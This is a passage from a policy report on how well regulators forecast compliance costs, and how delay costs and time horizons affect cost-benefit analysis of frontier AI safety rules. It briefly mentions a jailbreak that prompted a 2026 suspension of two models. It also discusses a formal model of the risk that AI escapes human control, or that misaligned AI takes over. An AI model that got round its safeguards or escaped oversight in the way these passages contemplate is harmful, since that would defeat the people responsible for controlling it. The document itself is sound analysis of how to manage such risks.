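State and foreign agencies made six of the 12 overestimates of unit cost, although they wrote only seven of the 25 rules.

Total cost is the cost per unit times the number of units, so an agency can estimate the unit cost accurately and still get the total wrong. OSHA accurately forecast the unit cost of its 1972 asbestos rule, but its total was too high because it overestimated how much asbestos workers were breathing before the rule. For its coke oven rule, OSHA underestimated the unit cost, yet the industry spent far less than forecast, largely because companies didn't fully comply. Both rules also achieved less than OSHA had promised.

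Other overestimates come from the way agencies work. An agency that expects a lawsuit may deliberately estimate the most a rule could cost. It often bases the figure on equipment already on the market. Companies asked for a price may quote the same equipment, since they have little reason to look for something cheaper before the rule is final. Agencies also soften rules at the last minute without updating the estimate. If an estimate is too low, the regulated companies complain and the agency corrects it, but nobody has the same incentive to report one that is too high.

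Harrington and colleagues describe an extreme overestimate from the 1970s. Officials expected that a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Once the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three cattle.

The sample isn't representative, because researchers can only study rules that have usable data. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare in regulation as a whole. Agencies overestimated costs for seven of those eight.

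### Do regulators overestimate costs in general?

EPA (2014) checked its own cost forecasts for five rules in four case studies, using a common framework described in *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations* (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, 2014). The agency acknowledged that scarce cost data limited the work. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) summarizes the results. For one rule, paper mills spent 55% less on equipment than EPA had forecast. EPA probably underestimated the unit cost of some types of locomotives, partly because fuel prices rose, but most of the evidence came from a single industry expert. For arsenic in drinking water, the researchers couldn't tell whether the forecast was too high or too low.

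In 2012, EPA released interim findings that suggested it had overestimated the costs of its rules. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association for construction companies, objected. AGC's *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) claims that the association's experience over the previous decade was "the exact opposite." Builders stand to gain from that conclusion, but the two sides may also be counting different things, because agencies' estimates usually leave out managers' time and disrupted production.

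Simpson (2011), then an economist at EPA, argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that forecasts can be unbiased even if most of them are too high. For example, a hypothetical rule might have a 90% chance of costing $80 million and a 10% chance of costing $280 million. Its expected cost is $100 million, so an unbiased forecast would be too high nine times out of ten. A law that lets officials suspend an AI model could similarly cost little in most years and an enormous amount in one.

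Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the unbiased forecast is $100 million. That forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, and the two ratios average 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate.

Simpson therefore fitted a line through the forecast and actual costs of 18 rules from four countries. If forecasts were unbiased, the line should start at zero and have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.95, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. But 18 rules are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.77 to 1.13, so actual costs could be a fifth below forecasts on average.

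The individual errors were much larger than any average bias. The forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. With errors of that size, a rule forecast to cost $100 million could cost anywhere from $9 million to $483 million.

Later reviews also find a weaker pattern than the 2000 study did. Simpson reports that OMB reviewed 47 rules in 2005. Of the 40 with comparable before-and-after cost figures, OMB found that 16 forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reviewed 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. An analyst who lowered only the cost estimates to correct for this would make rules look better than they are.

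Fraas and colleagues examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and declined to draw a general conclusion. They could judge the total cost of only three rules, and EPA had probably overestimated two of them. They learned more about why estimates were wrong. For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in a different way than EPA had expected. The most common source of error was a bad baseline, which affected the estimates for eight rules, followed by a failure to allow properly for new technology, which affected six.

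### Sulfur dioxide: cheaper methods

Sulfur dioxide trading is the usual example of a rule that cost less than expected. In 1990, Congress capped emissions from power plants and let their owners trade permits, each covering one ton. Early industry estimates put the cost as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999, according to Harrington and colleagues.

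Power companies had found cheaper ways to comply. Analysts had assumed that older boilers could burn a mix with only 5% low-sulfur coal, but after experiments and minor modifications some plants managed 40%. Scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, broke down less often than expected and removed about 95% of the sulfur instead of the predicted 80 to 85%. The baseline was also wrong, because emissions would have fallen by about two million tons without the rule, due to railroad deregulation, which made low-sulfur coal cheaper to transport, and other outside changes.

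Comparing $1,500 with $75 exaggerates the government's error, though. The higher figure came from industry, and a permit's price reflects the cost of cutting one more ton, not the average cost. EPA had forecast total costs of $700 million to $1.5 billion a year. Fraas and colleagues report that companies spent about $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996. Total spending was close to the forecast even though each ton cost less to cut, because companies installed many expensive scrubbers early and cut emissions more than required, saving the spare permits for later.

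Morgenstern also describes a study of the program in 2002, which found that companies were using a more expensive method than necessary at almost a quarter of the generating units. The researchers blamed state politics and institutions.

Costs could fall because Congress capped total emissions and let companies choose how to meet the cap. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, similarly concludes from EPA's reappraisal of its mercury rule that flexible rules tend to cost less and make it easier for companies to adapt to unexpected events. It also recommends escape hatches for cases where costs turn out much higher than expected.

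### Costs that rose

EPA's 2010 renewable fuel rule shows the danger of relying on a technology that doesn't exist yet. The rule required fuel companies to use growing amounts of biofuel. EPA expected much of it to be ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, but producers never made enough. Companies could trade credits for biofuel, and Morgenstern reports that in 2013 credit prices exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%. Those prices are an upper limit on the cost and probably included some speculation. They fell after EPA announced it would reduce the required amounts. An analyst who assumes that automated compliance tools for AI rules will arrive on schedule could make the same mistake.

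Nuclear power is the usual example of costs that grew for decades. American reactors finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much for the same capacity, adjusted for inflation, as those finished in the early 1970s. Regulators tightened safety requirements throughout that period, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and builders sometimes had to redo completed work on plants still under construction.

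People disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blame changing requirements for most of it. Others point to high interest rates, custom designs, poor project management and falling productivity on building sites. These causes are hard to separate because a new requirement can delay a project, which adds supervision and interest costs. The quality premiums on concrete and steel that O'Keefe and Frazier cite don't settle the question because they leave out the cost of delays.

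Some of the growth might have happened without new rules. Harrington and colleagues cite research that found "pervasive and massive" cost increases in defense projects and in private projects that were the first of their kind. One reason is that planners choose the components with the lowest estimates, which are the most likely to be too low. A data center designed to withstand a foreign intelligence service would be a project of this kind.

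Studies of individual rules can also miss the growth of a whole program. Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste, was meant for a few large sites, but its scope grew enormously. Even if an agency correctly forecasts the cost of every new rule, the program can cost far more than legislators expected when they created it.

### Which errors are likely for frontier AI?

Baseline errors are probably the most likely kind, because developers change their safety practices within months, often in response to an incident, as OpenAI did when it added monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. An estimate of the cost of legally requiring such monitoring would have counted almost all of it as new spending in early 2026, but much of it as existing practice by late 2026.

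Developers are most likely to find cheaper methods where the law lets them choose how to comply. Under the state laws, a developer writes its own safety framework and can replace an expensive test with a cheaper one that works as well. It has much less freedom with an audit, because the law specifies the service and limits who can provide it. Forecasts based on today's methods are therefore more likely to be too high for testing and monitoring than for audits.

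Developers can also save by complying once for the whole company. Fraas and colleagues describe a rule on car paint for which EPA expected most factories to install expensive pollution controls. Carmakers reformulated their paint instead, and one company negotiated with its supplier on behalf of all its factories. Similarly, a developer could build one monitoring system for all its models, in which case multiplying the cost of one system by the number of models would overestimate the total.

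The small number of developers makes any forecast less reliable. Suppose each company's actual cost differs from the forecast by a standard deviation of 50%, independently of the others, and all the companies are the same size. The error in the total has a standard deviation of 50% divided by the square root of the number of companies, which is 0.2% for the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy act and 22% for five frontier developers. Errors that affect every company, such as a wrong price for computing power, don't average out.

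Regulators will also depend on developers for cost data, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Companies usually have a reason to exaggerate the cost of a rule they oppose. But a company may support a rule that hurts its competitors more, giving it a reason to understate the cost. Harrington and colleagues suggest that DuPont may have seen the phaseout of ozone-depleting chemicals as a chance to gain market share because it held patents on substitutes. A large AI developer that already pays for outside assessments could be in a similar position. Regulators should therefore ask for invoices and staffing records as well as estimates.

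Incomplete compliance would be hard to detect, since outsiders can't easily see how thoroughly a developer tests its models. If spending turned out to be half the forecast, the developer might have found a better method or skipped half the work. A later study would need to record what developers spent, how many tests they ran, and how demanding those tests were.

Changing standards are the main reason to expect forecasts to be too low. The closest parallel with nuclear power is securing model weights, because new requirements could force a developer to rebuild a data center already under construction. Revising a written framework costs much less. Regulators could reduce this risk by applying new physical security standards only to sites that developers haven't started building, though older sites would have weaker protection.

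Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan a rule's later evaluation when they adopt it, so they collect the right data from the start. Good records seem to help with forecasting too. Simpson describes eight Dutch environmental rules whose combined cost forecast of just over €12 billion was only 13% too high. Researchers credited this accuracy to unusually good national statistics. For frontier AI, Illinois could ask developers, before its audit requirement begins in 2028, what they spend on outside assessments. Researchers often compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold, but too few developers are near the frontier thresholds for that to work well, so each developer's own spending before the rule may be the best baseline.

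## What does slower development cost, and how does the horizon change the answer?

A safety requirement can delay a model, and the delay can easily cost more than the compliance work. The Future Society's average for the outside evaluation of a 10^26 FLOP model is 5.7 months. If the model had to wait for that evaluation and would have been worth $100 million a year to its developer and customers, the delay would cost $47.5 million, compared with €1.41 million for the compliance work.

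Many requirements don't delay development, since a developer can publish a framework and file incident reports while it keeps training and selling models. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, but they don't measure the effect. Delay comes mainly from rules that make a developer wait for approval, move chips from training to safety work, or switch off a model.

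### Lost services, lost revenue and lost leads

Suppose a customer would have paid $100 for an AI service worth $150 to them, and the developer would have spent $30 providing it. If a delay prevents the sale, the customer loses $50 and the developer loses $70, so society loses $120. Adding the $150 of lost service to the $100 of lost revenue would overstate the loss at $250, because that sum includes the payment twice and omits the $30 the developer saves.

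If the customer buys from a rival instead, most of the developer's loss is the rival's gain. The customer loses only the difference in quality or price. The rival's location also matters to a national government. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, US agencies focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, so they would count profit that moves to a Chinese developer as a loss, but not profit that moves to another American one. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus includes a warning that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence of how large the loss would be.

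Developers may also value their lead far more than society does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms both competitors equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gets $100 billion, the loser gets nothing, and whichever company deploys first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them D.

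- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × $100 billion − 0.2 × D.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × D.

The difference is $80 billion, however large D is. A company in this position would see any delay as very expensive, even if a slower race would leave everyone better off. An analyst who asks developers what a delay costs them will get this private figure. If a rule slows all the competitors equally, someone still wins the prize, and most of the $80 billion isn't a cost to society.

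Tan's result depends on the race having already started. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two competitors choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, cooperation is stable if the loss from the catastrophe would exceed the winner's gain.

### A late model and a slower pace

How the cost of delay grows with the horizon depends on whether the developer catches up with its original schedule. Suppose a hypothetical developer releases a model at the start of every year, and each model adds $100 million a year to the value of its services. A safety review takes three months. The table compares three ways the review could affect the release schedule, using undiscounted figures.

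| Effect of the review | Loss over two years | Loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model is late | $25 million | $25 million |
| Every model is three months late | $50 million | $250 million |
| Every model takes three months longer to follow the last | $75 million | $1,200 million |

In the last case the delays add up. The first model is three months late, the second six months late and the eighth two years late, while the ninth and tenth don't arrive within the decade. Over two years the loss is three times as large as for a single late model, but over ten years it is 48 times as large.

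An analyst therefore has to know whether the developer can begin work on the next model during the review. If it can, the review pushes the whole schedule back only once. A rule that takes chips away from research is more likely to slow every model, although the developer might buy more chips to replace them.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have measured the effect of regulation on innovation in several industries, but not yet for frontier AI. Medical devices are probably the best comparison for the cost of waiting. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared how long the US Food and Drug Administration took to approve the first device of each kind with how long it took to approve later ones. The first devices took 34% longer, or 7.2 extra months. Stern estimated the cost of that delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device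 to market, and found that small companies were less likely to introduce the first device of a kind.

The novelty of the technology explained little of the extra time, but approvals became faster once the agency published objective guidelines for a type of device. The first verifications under the FRONTIER Act would probably also be slow because verifiers would be applying new criteria, and clear guidance from the Commerce Department could shorten them.

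Regulation can also affect which companies innovate. In France, many labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that size. Using a model of economic growth fitted to the data, the paper estimated that the rules reduce economy-wide innovation by more than 5%. The reduction was limited to incremental inventions.

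The American AI laws also have a size threshold, at $500 million in revenue, but a developer has much less reason to stay below it. An audit costing $1.5 million a year would be 0.3% of revenue for a company at the threshold. A company might be more willing to keep its training compute just under 10^26 FLOP than to hold down its revenue.

The largest estimate comes from a study of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared, and launches of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, the paper estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. An analysis over a short horizon would miss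 much of that loss, because it comes from apps that would have succeeded but were never launched.

That figure doesn't include the value of better privacy. The privacy law also applies to one-person developers, whereas the state AI laws put most duties on a handful of very large companies. Frontier rules could still reduce entry indirectly, for example if waiting for a verifier delayed a new competitor's first model more than an established company's later models.

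Accidents also slow a technology's development. In the late 1980s, jaw implants coated with Teflon began to fail, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Some suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that implant patents fell by about a third. Lost trust can also end the use of a technology that still works. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and shut down the last three in 2023.

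Neither case proves that stricter rules beforehand would have produced more innovation. Proving that would require knowing how much the rules would have slowed the technology and how many accidents they would have prevented. But the cases do show that progress can be interrupted without regulation, so a baseline without regulation shouldn't treat progress as uninterrupted. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, were voluntary.

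### What did the interruptions of 2026 cost?

The closest real example of a suspension order involves two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

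The dispute began after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic refused to withdraw the models voluntarily because it considered the jailbreak too narrow (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

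The withdrawal therefore lasted about 18 days. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, as The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reported. At that rate the company would have earned about $2.3 billion from all its products in 18 days. The revenue it lost directly was probably a small fraction of that, for several reasons:

- Customers could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two models.
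- Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, and few businesses could have come to depend on it.
- Subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22, so Anthropic would have earned little additional money from them for more than half of the period.

The refunds were only transfers. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reports that customers who upgraded after June 9 could cancel before June 20 and get a partial refund.

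Later financial reports don't isolate the loss. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning about "material revenue losses" from the company's prospectus, but that warning concerns federal actions in February, when the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. For measures like the June controls, Reuters quotes a warning about reputational harm, without a figure. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Zvi considers this slow for Anthropic and mainly blames stronger competition and weaker models. The third quarter began on July 1, so its slower growth doesn't measure sales lost during the withdrawal. If the withdrawal reduced June revenue, it would have made third-quarter growth look faster.

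Some customers may have been harmed much more than the average. Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued the government and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to Lau and colleagues. A plaintiff has an incentive to describe its losses as severe, but a small company that builds its product on one model does have fewer alternatives. Fortune (2026) speculated that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries. Either effect could last for years without showing up in Anthropic's June sales.

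A longer suspension would be more expensive per day. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional suspension could last two and a half times as long as this one and affect a model that businesses had used for months. The developer would also save little while the model was off. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out. Unless the company found another use for the chips, its profit would fall by almost as much as its revenue.

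OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and shelved a planned release, but it gave no figure for what the delays cost. If a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and lasts four years, leaving it idle for two weeks wastes roughly $29 million to $48 million of hardware spending. The true cost of a pause could be lower, because the developer can use the chips to serve customers, or much higher if the pause delays an important model.

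### Gan's model of a slower frontier

With so little data, estimates of what years of slower development would cost have to come from formal models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one leading AI laboratory from the point when its AI can fully automate software engineering to the point when its AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this takes 18 months without regulation.

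The laboratory's computing power, K, doubles every six months. The laboratory divides it among capability research (share x), safety research (share s) and serving customers (share i), each of which has its own equation. At full speed, x is 50%, s is 5% and i is 45%.

**Capability.** F measures how capable the strongest model is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

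Quadrupling research computing doubles the speed. The factor φ rises tenfold from start to end because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

**Safety knowledge.** Safety research adds to a stock, S, which protects every later model as well as the current one.

monthly growth of S = a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

The number a measures how productive safety research is, and nobody knows its value. If a = 1, a month of research with the usual 5% share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger. Using all computing power for safety would multiply that share by 20 but increase learning only 2.74 times, because extra computing power has diminishing returns.

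**Hazard.** The hazard is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it hasn't happened yet.

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having the current model in operation, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Both grow with capability and shrink with safety knowledge. Slowing down doesn't change the total danger from the steps, but it adds months in which a dangerous model is running. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

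**Services.** Customers get value each month according to this equation:

service value = √(quality × i × K)

Quality rises tenfold as capability goes from 0 to 1. Gan adds up the monthly values, discounted at 3% a year. The total can be used to compare policies, but it isn't in dollars.

### Which policies keep both promises?

Gan's regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 4.92% a month for the three leading companies together, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development. By Gan's account of the proposals, a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

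If nobody had learned anything about safety by the end of development, running the final model would carry 57 times the permitted hazard. With a = 1 and all computing power devoted to safety research, the laboratory would need about 17 months to learn enough to meet the limit. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so the laboratory cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

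A plan that Gan calls *learn-then-replay* comes close to that limit. The laboratory first spends up to a year on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. After a year, its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken 50% of it now takes 12.5%. The laboratory can divide the rest between safety and customers.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it stays under the hazard limit | Catastrophe risk at a = 1 | Service loss, two years | Service loss, five years |
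|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Exceeds it at a = 1 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| One year of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| One year of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

Using all the spare compute for safety gives the strongest protection. Even if safety research turned out to be only 69% as productive as assumed, the catastrophe risk would be 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months. They lose much less service if the safety share returns to its usual 5%, because they then get 82.5% of a much larger amount of computing power. However, that policy exceeds the hazard limit at a = 1, so it doesn't meet the same safety requirements.

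The last policy in the table keeps them if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. Good evidence about productivity would therefore save customers a lot. A regulator that could rule out values below a = 1 could choose a policy that costs 4.1% of five-year service value, instead of the 13% it would have to accept if it could rule out only values below 0.69.

### Two years, five years and ten

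The percentage losses fall over time because full service resumes once development ends, which happens in month 30 under both policies with a full year of learning. From then on, customers get what they would have had without the delay, so the total loss stops growing while the value of the services keeps rising with the laboratory's computing power. In the full-speed case, customers get 13.65 times as much value in five years as in two.

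The next table converts the percentages into Gan's units of service value. Gan reports the results for two and five years, and the rows for three and ten years are calculated with the same equations.

| Horizon | Full-speed value | Loss with all spare compute to safety | Loss with the usual safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 72 | 72 (100%) | 37 (51%) |
| Three years | 208 | 129 (62%) | 47 (22%) |
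| Five years | 985 | 129 (13%) | 47 (4.7%) |
| Ten years | 29,040 | 129 (0.4%) | 47 (0.2%) |

Under the most protective policy, extending the horizon from two years to five lowers the percentage loss from 100% to 13% but raises the absolute loss from 72 to 129. A two-year analysis makes the policy look ruinous, yet it leaves out 44% of what customers lose, because they go without service for another six months, when it would have been very valuable. The five-year analysis includes the whole loss, but expressing it as a percentage makes it look small.

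The horizon matters if a law limits service losses to a percentage. A 5% limit allows a loss of 3.6 units over two years and 49 units over five. The policy with the usual safety share, which loses 47 units in the end, would fail the two-year test badly but pass the five-year one. Analysts should report the percentage, the absolute loss, and the date when full service resumes.

Long-horizon results call for caution because these loss estimates depend more on the assumed growth in computing power than on anything in the safety policy. The ten-year loss shrinks to 0.4% only because computing power is assumed to keep doubling every six months, growing about a millionfold in a decade. If that growth stopped in month 30, the most protective policy would reduce five-year value by 29% and ten-year value by 13%.

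The cost also depends on how long development takes. Gan repeats the calculation with development taking 36 months at full speed instead of 18. Under the most protective policy, customers then get nothing until month 48, and the policy's five-year cost rises from 13% to 43%.

### What the model leaves out

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint written in November 2026. Its numbers, including the 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than from data. Gan chose the 8.3% monthly effect of safety research so that a one-year pause would reduce the risk to 40%, which is also one of the project's judgments.

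Other forecasts of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, customers would lose just as much service under the most protective policy, but the policy could remove at most 10 percentage points of risk.

In the model, capability also stops rising at the end of the development period, so a delayed laboratory always catches up completely. If AI kept improving after that point, a laboratory a year behind could stay a year behind, and customers would lose something every year. The five-year and ten-year losses would be larger than those in the table.

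The assumption about money is at least as generous. Computing power in the model keeps doubling during the 30 months when the laboratory has no customers. A real company would have trouble paying for that. Zvi, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Without revenue, Anthropic would need investors or a government to pay its bills. Otherwise it would have to buy fewer chips, which would also slow safety research.

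Gan represents the rival only as the 12-month deadline. If a real competitor kept selling its models, customers could switch to it, so they would lose less than Gan calculates and the regulated laboratory would lose more. The world would also get less protection, because the rival's models would carry their own risk.

The model doesn't adjust the value of services for the chance that no one survives to use them. In the full-speed case, it counts all the services from years three to five, even though that case has a 75% chance of catastrophe before then. Gan reports service losses and catastrophe risk separately and doesn't convert one into the other.

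Slowing down could increase the risk. In Gan's model, if safety research achieved nothing, a rule that held capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would run for longer. Customers would also lose services.

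## What do short analyses leave out of the benefits?

A developer starts paying for a safety rule as soon as it hires staff, buys hardware or holds back a model. Most of the benefits come later, so a two-year analysis includes the most expensive part of the rule and little of the protection. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the OMB office that reviews major federal rules, states in a footnote to *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* that the benefits of a single rule "never accrue substantially before costs."

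Short analyses can probably capture some benefits, since better monitoring could catch an intruder in its first week. But frontier AI rules aim at rare harms, and much of their value comes from what developers and regulators learn over time.

### Why the benefits come late

Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%. The expected benefit is the same every year, so a two-year analysis counts only two years of it, or none if the rule takes two years to start working. The benefit would be even harder to see in the record of actual events. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% without the rule and 92.3% with it, so most decades would have no catastrophe either way. Proving from the record alone that the rule worked, at the usual statistical standards, would require more than 10,000 years of data.

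Safety research for one AI model can also make later ones safer. In Gan's model, research reduces all later danger, which is greatest at the end, when the AI models are most capable. Most of the value of the first month's research therefore comes from reducing the danger of AI models that don't exist yet. An analyst who credits a testing rule only with the harm it prevents from the models tested in its first two years will miss that value. Some of that value may never be realized, though, because a method that works on today's models could fail on a different kind of model.

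The benefits of incident reports can also take years to arrive. In year 1, a developer might report a break-in. The regulator might notice in year 2 that three companies had the same weakness, change the rule in year 3 and see developers comply in year 4. A two-year analysis would include the cost of every report but none of the break-ins that the new rule prevented. If the regulator never reads the reports carefully, even the ten-year benefit is close to zero.

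### A rule that fails over two years and passes over ten

A hypothetical rule shows how much the horizon matters. It costs developers $300 million at once and $50 million at the end of each year. From year 3 it cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.002 × $100 billion = $200 million a year. The net value over T years at discount rate r, in millions of dollars, is

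net value = −300 − (sum of 50 / (1 + r)^t for t = 1 to T) + (sum of 200 / (1 + r)^t for t = 3 to T)

At 7%, the higher of the two rates in the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the three parts come to:

| Horizon | Set-up cost | Yearly costs | Benefits | Net value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | −300 | −90 | 0 | −390 |
| Five years | −300 | −205 | +458 | −47 |
| Ten years | −300 | −351 | +1,043 | +392 |

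From year 3 onward, each year adds $150 million before discounting. In year 6 that is worth $100 million in today's money, enough to turn the total positive. At a 3% discount rate, the totals are −$396 million over two years, +$4 million over five and +$597 million over ten. So the discount rate affects whether the rule roughly breaks even or falls short over five years, but it doesn't change whether the total is positive or negative over two years or ten.

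Extending the horizon doesn't always increase a rule's estimated net benefit. If changes in the technology make the requirement less effective, so that its benefit shrinks by 20% a year after year 3, the ten-year net benefit at a 7% discount rate is −$67 million. By year 10 the rule prevents only $42 million of expected loss a year and still costs $50 million, so extending the analysis further makes the result worse. An analyst who uses a longer horizon should therefore consider how long the rule will keep working. The start date matters too. If the full benefit begins in year 5 instead of year 3, the ten-year net benefit falls from $392 million to $76 million.

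### Acting early and waiting

The example treats the size of the benefit as known. When nobody knows whether a rule works, being able to learn more before deciding has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*.

Suppose another rule costs $100 million a year. There is a 30% chance that it prevents $300 million of harm a year and a 70% chance that it prevents none. The expected benefit is $90 million a year, so over ten years the rule loses $100 million on average, before discounting, and a standard calculation rejects it. Now suppose that two years of experience would show whether the rule works, and that the government could then repeal it for free:

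- In the first two years, the expected result is 2 × ($90 million − $100 million) = −$20 million.
- In the next eight, the government keeps the rule only if it works, which is worth 0.3 × 8 × ($300 million − $100 million) = $480 million.

The total is +$460 million. The rule is worth adopting before anyone knows its benefits, because the government can stop paying for it if it turns out to be useless.

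This argument can also favor waiting. The next table compares adopting the rule now with delaying the decision for two years. In half the cases, developers must also spend $300 million on setup and can't recover that money.

| Expected value over ten years ($ million) | Adopt now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rule produces the information | 460 | 340 |
| The information arrives anyway | 460 | 480 |
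| Only the rule produces it, with $300 million of set-up | 160 | 40 |
| It arrives anyway, with $300 million of set-up | 160 | 390 |

Waiting wastes two years if only the rule can produce the information. Waiting is slightly better if independent research would settle the question anyway, and much better if the set-up cost is also large and unrecoverable. Incident reporting is closest to the first row, since regulators can't learn from incidents that companies keep to themselves. A requirement to rebuild data centers is closer to the last row.

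Two years is too short to tell whether a rule prevents rare catastrophes, as the 10,000-year figure shows. Data from those years can show what compliance costs, how often tests find dangerous abilities, and how many near misses companies report, but these are only indirect signs of whether the rule works. The option value of a real AI rule is therefore likely to be smaller than in the example.

Rules are also rarely easy to repeal. Audit firms that depend on mandatory work will lobby to keep it, and companies that have paid for compliance systems may be content for new competitors to face the same expense. A legislature can make a rule easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, but developers will then be reluctant to invest in equipment that won't pay off before the rule expires.

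The strongest reason to act early is that some harms can't be reversed either. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to AI. Under this principle, which comes largely from environmental law, governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before taking preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. The scholars argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

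The table can show how much irreversible harm the rule would have to prevent to outweigh the case for waiting. In the last row, waiting is ahead by $230 million. Adopting the rule now would break even with waiting if it prevented $205 million of expected harm in each of the first two years, instead of $90 million. Cutting the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points is worth about that much, so a fairly small change in the chance of a very large loss can change which option is better.

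But the precautionary principle doesn't determine how much a government should spend, and a safety requirement can also do harm that is hard to undo. Customers never recover the services they went without, and a laboratory that falls behind may not catch up. A government that applies the principle only to the risks of regulating too late will overlook these losses.

### Procedures that count only costs

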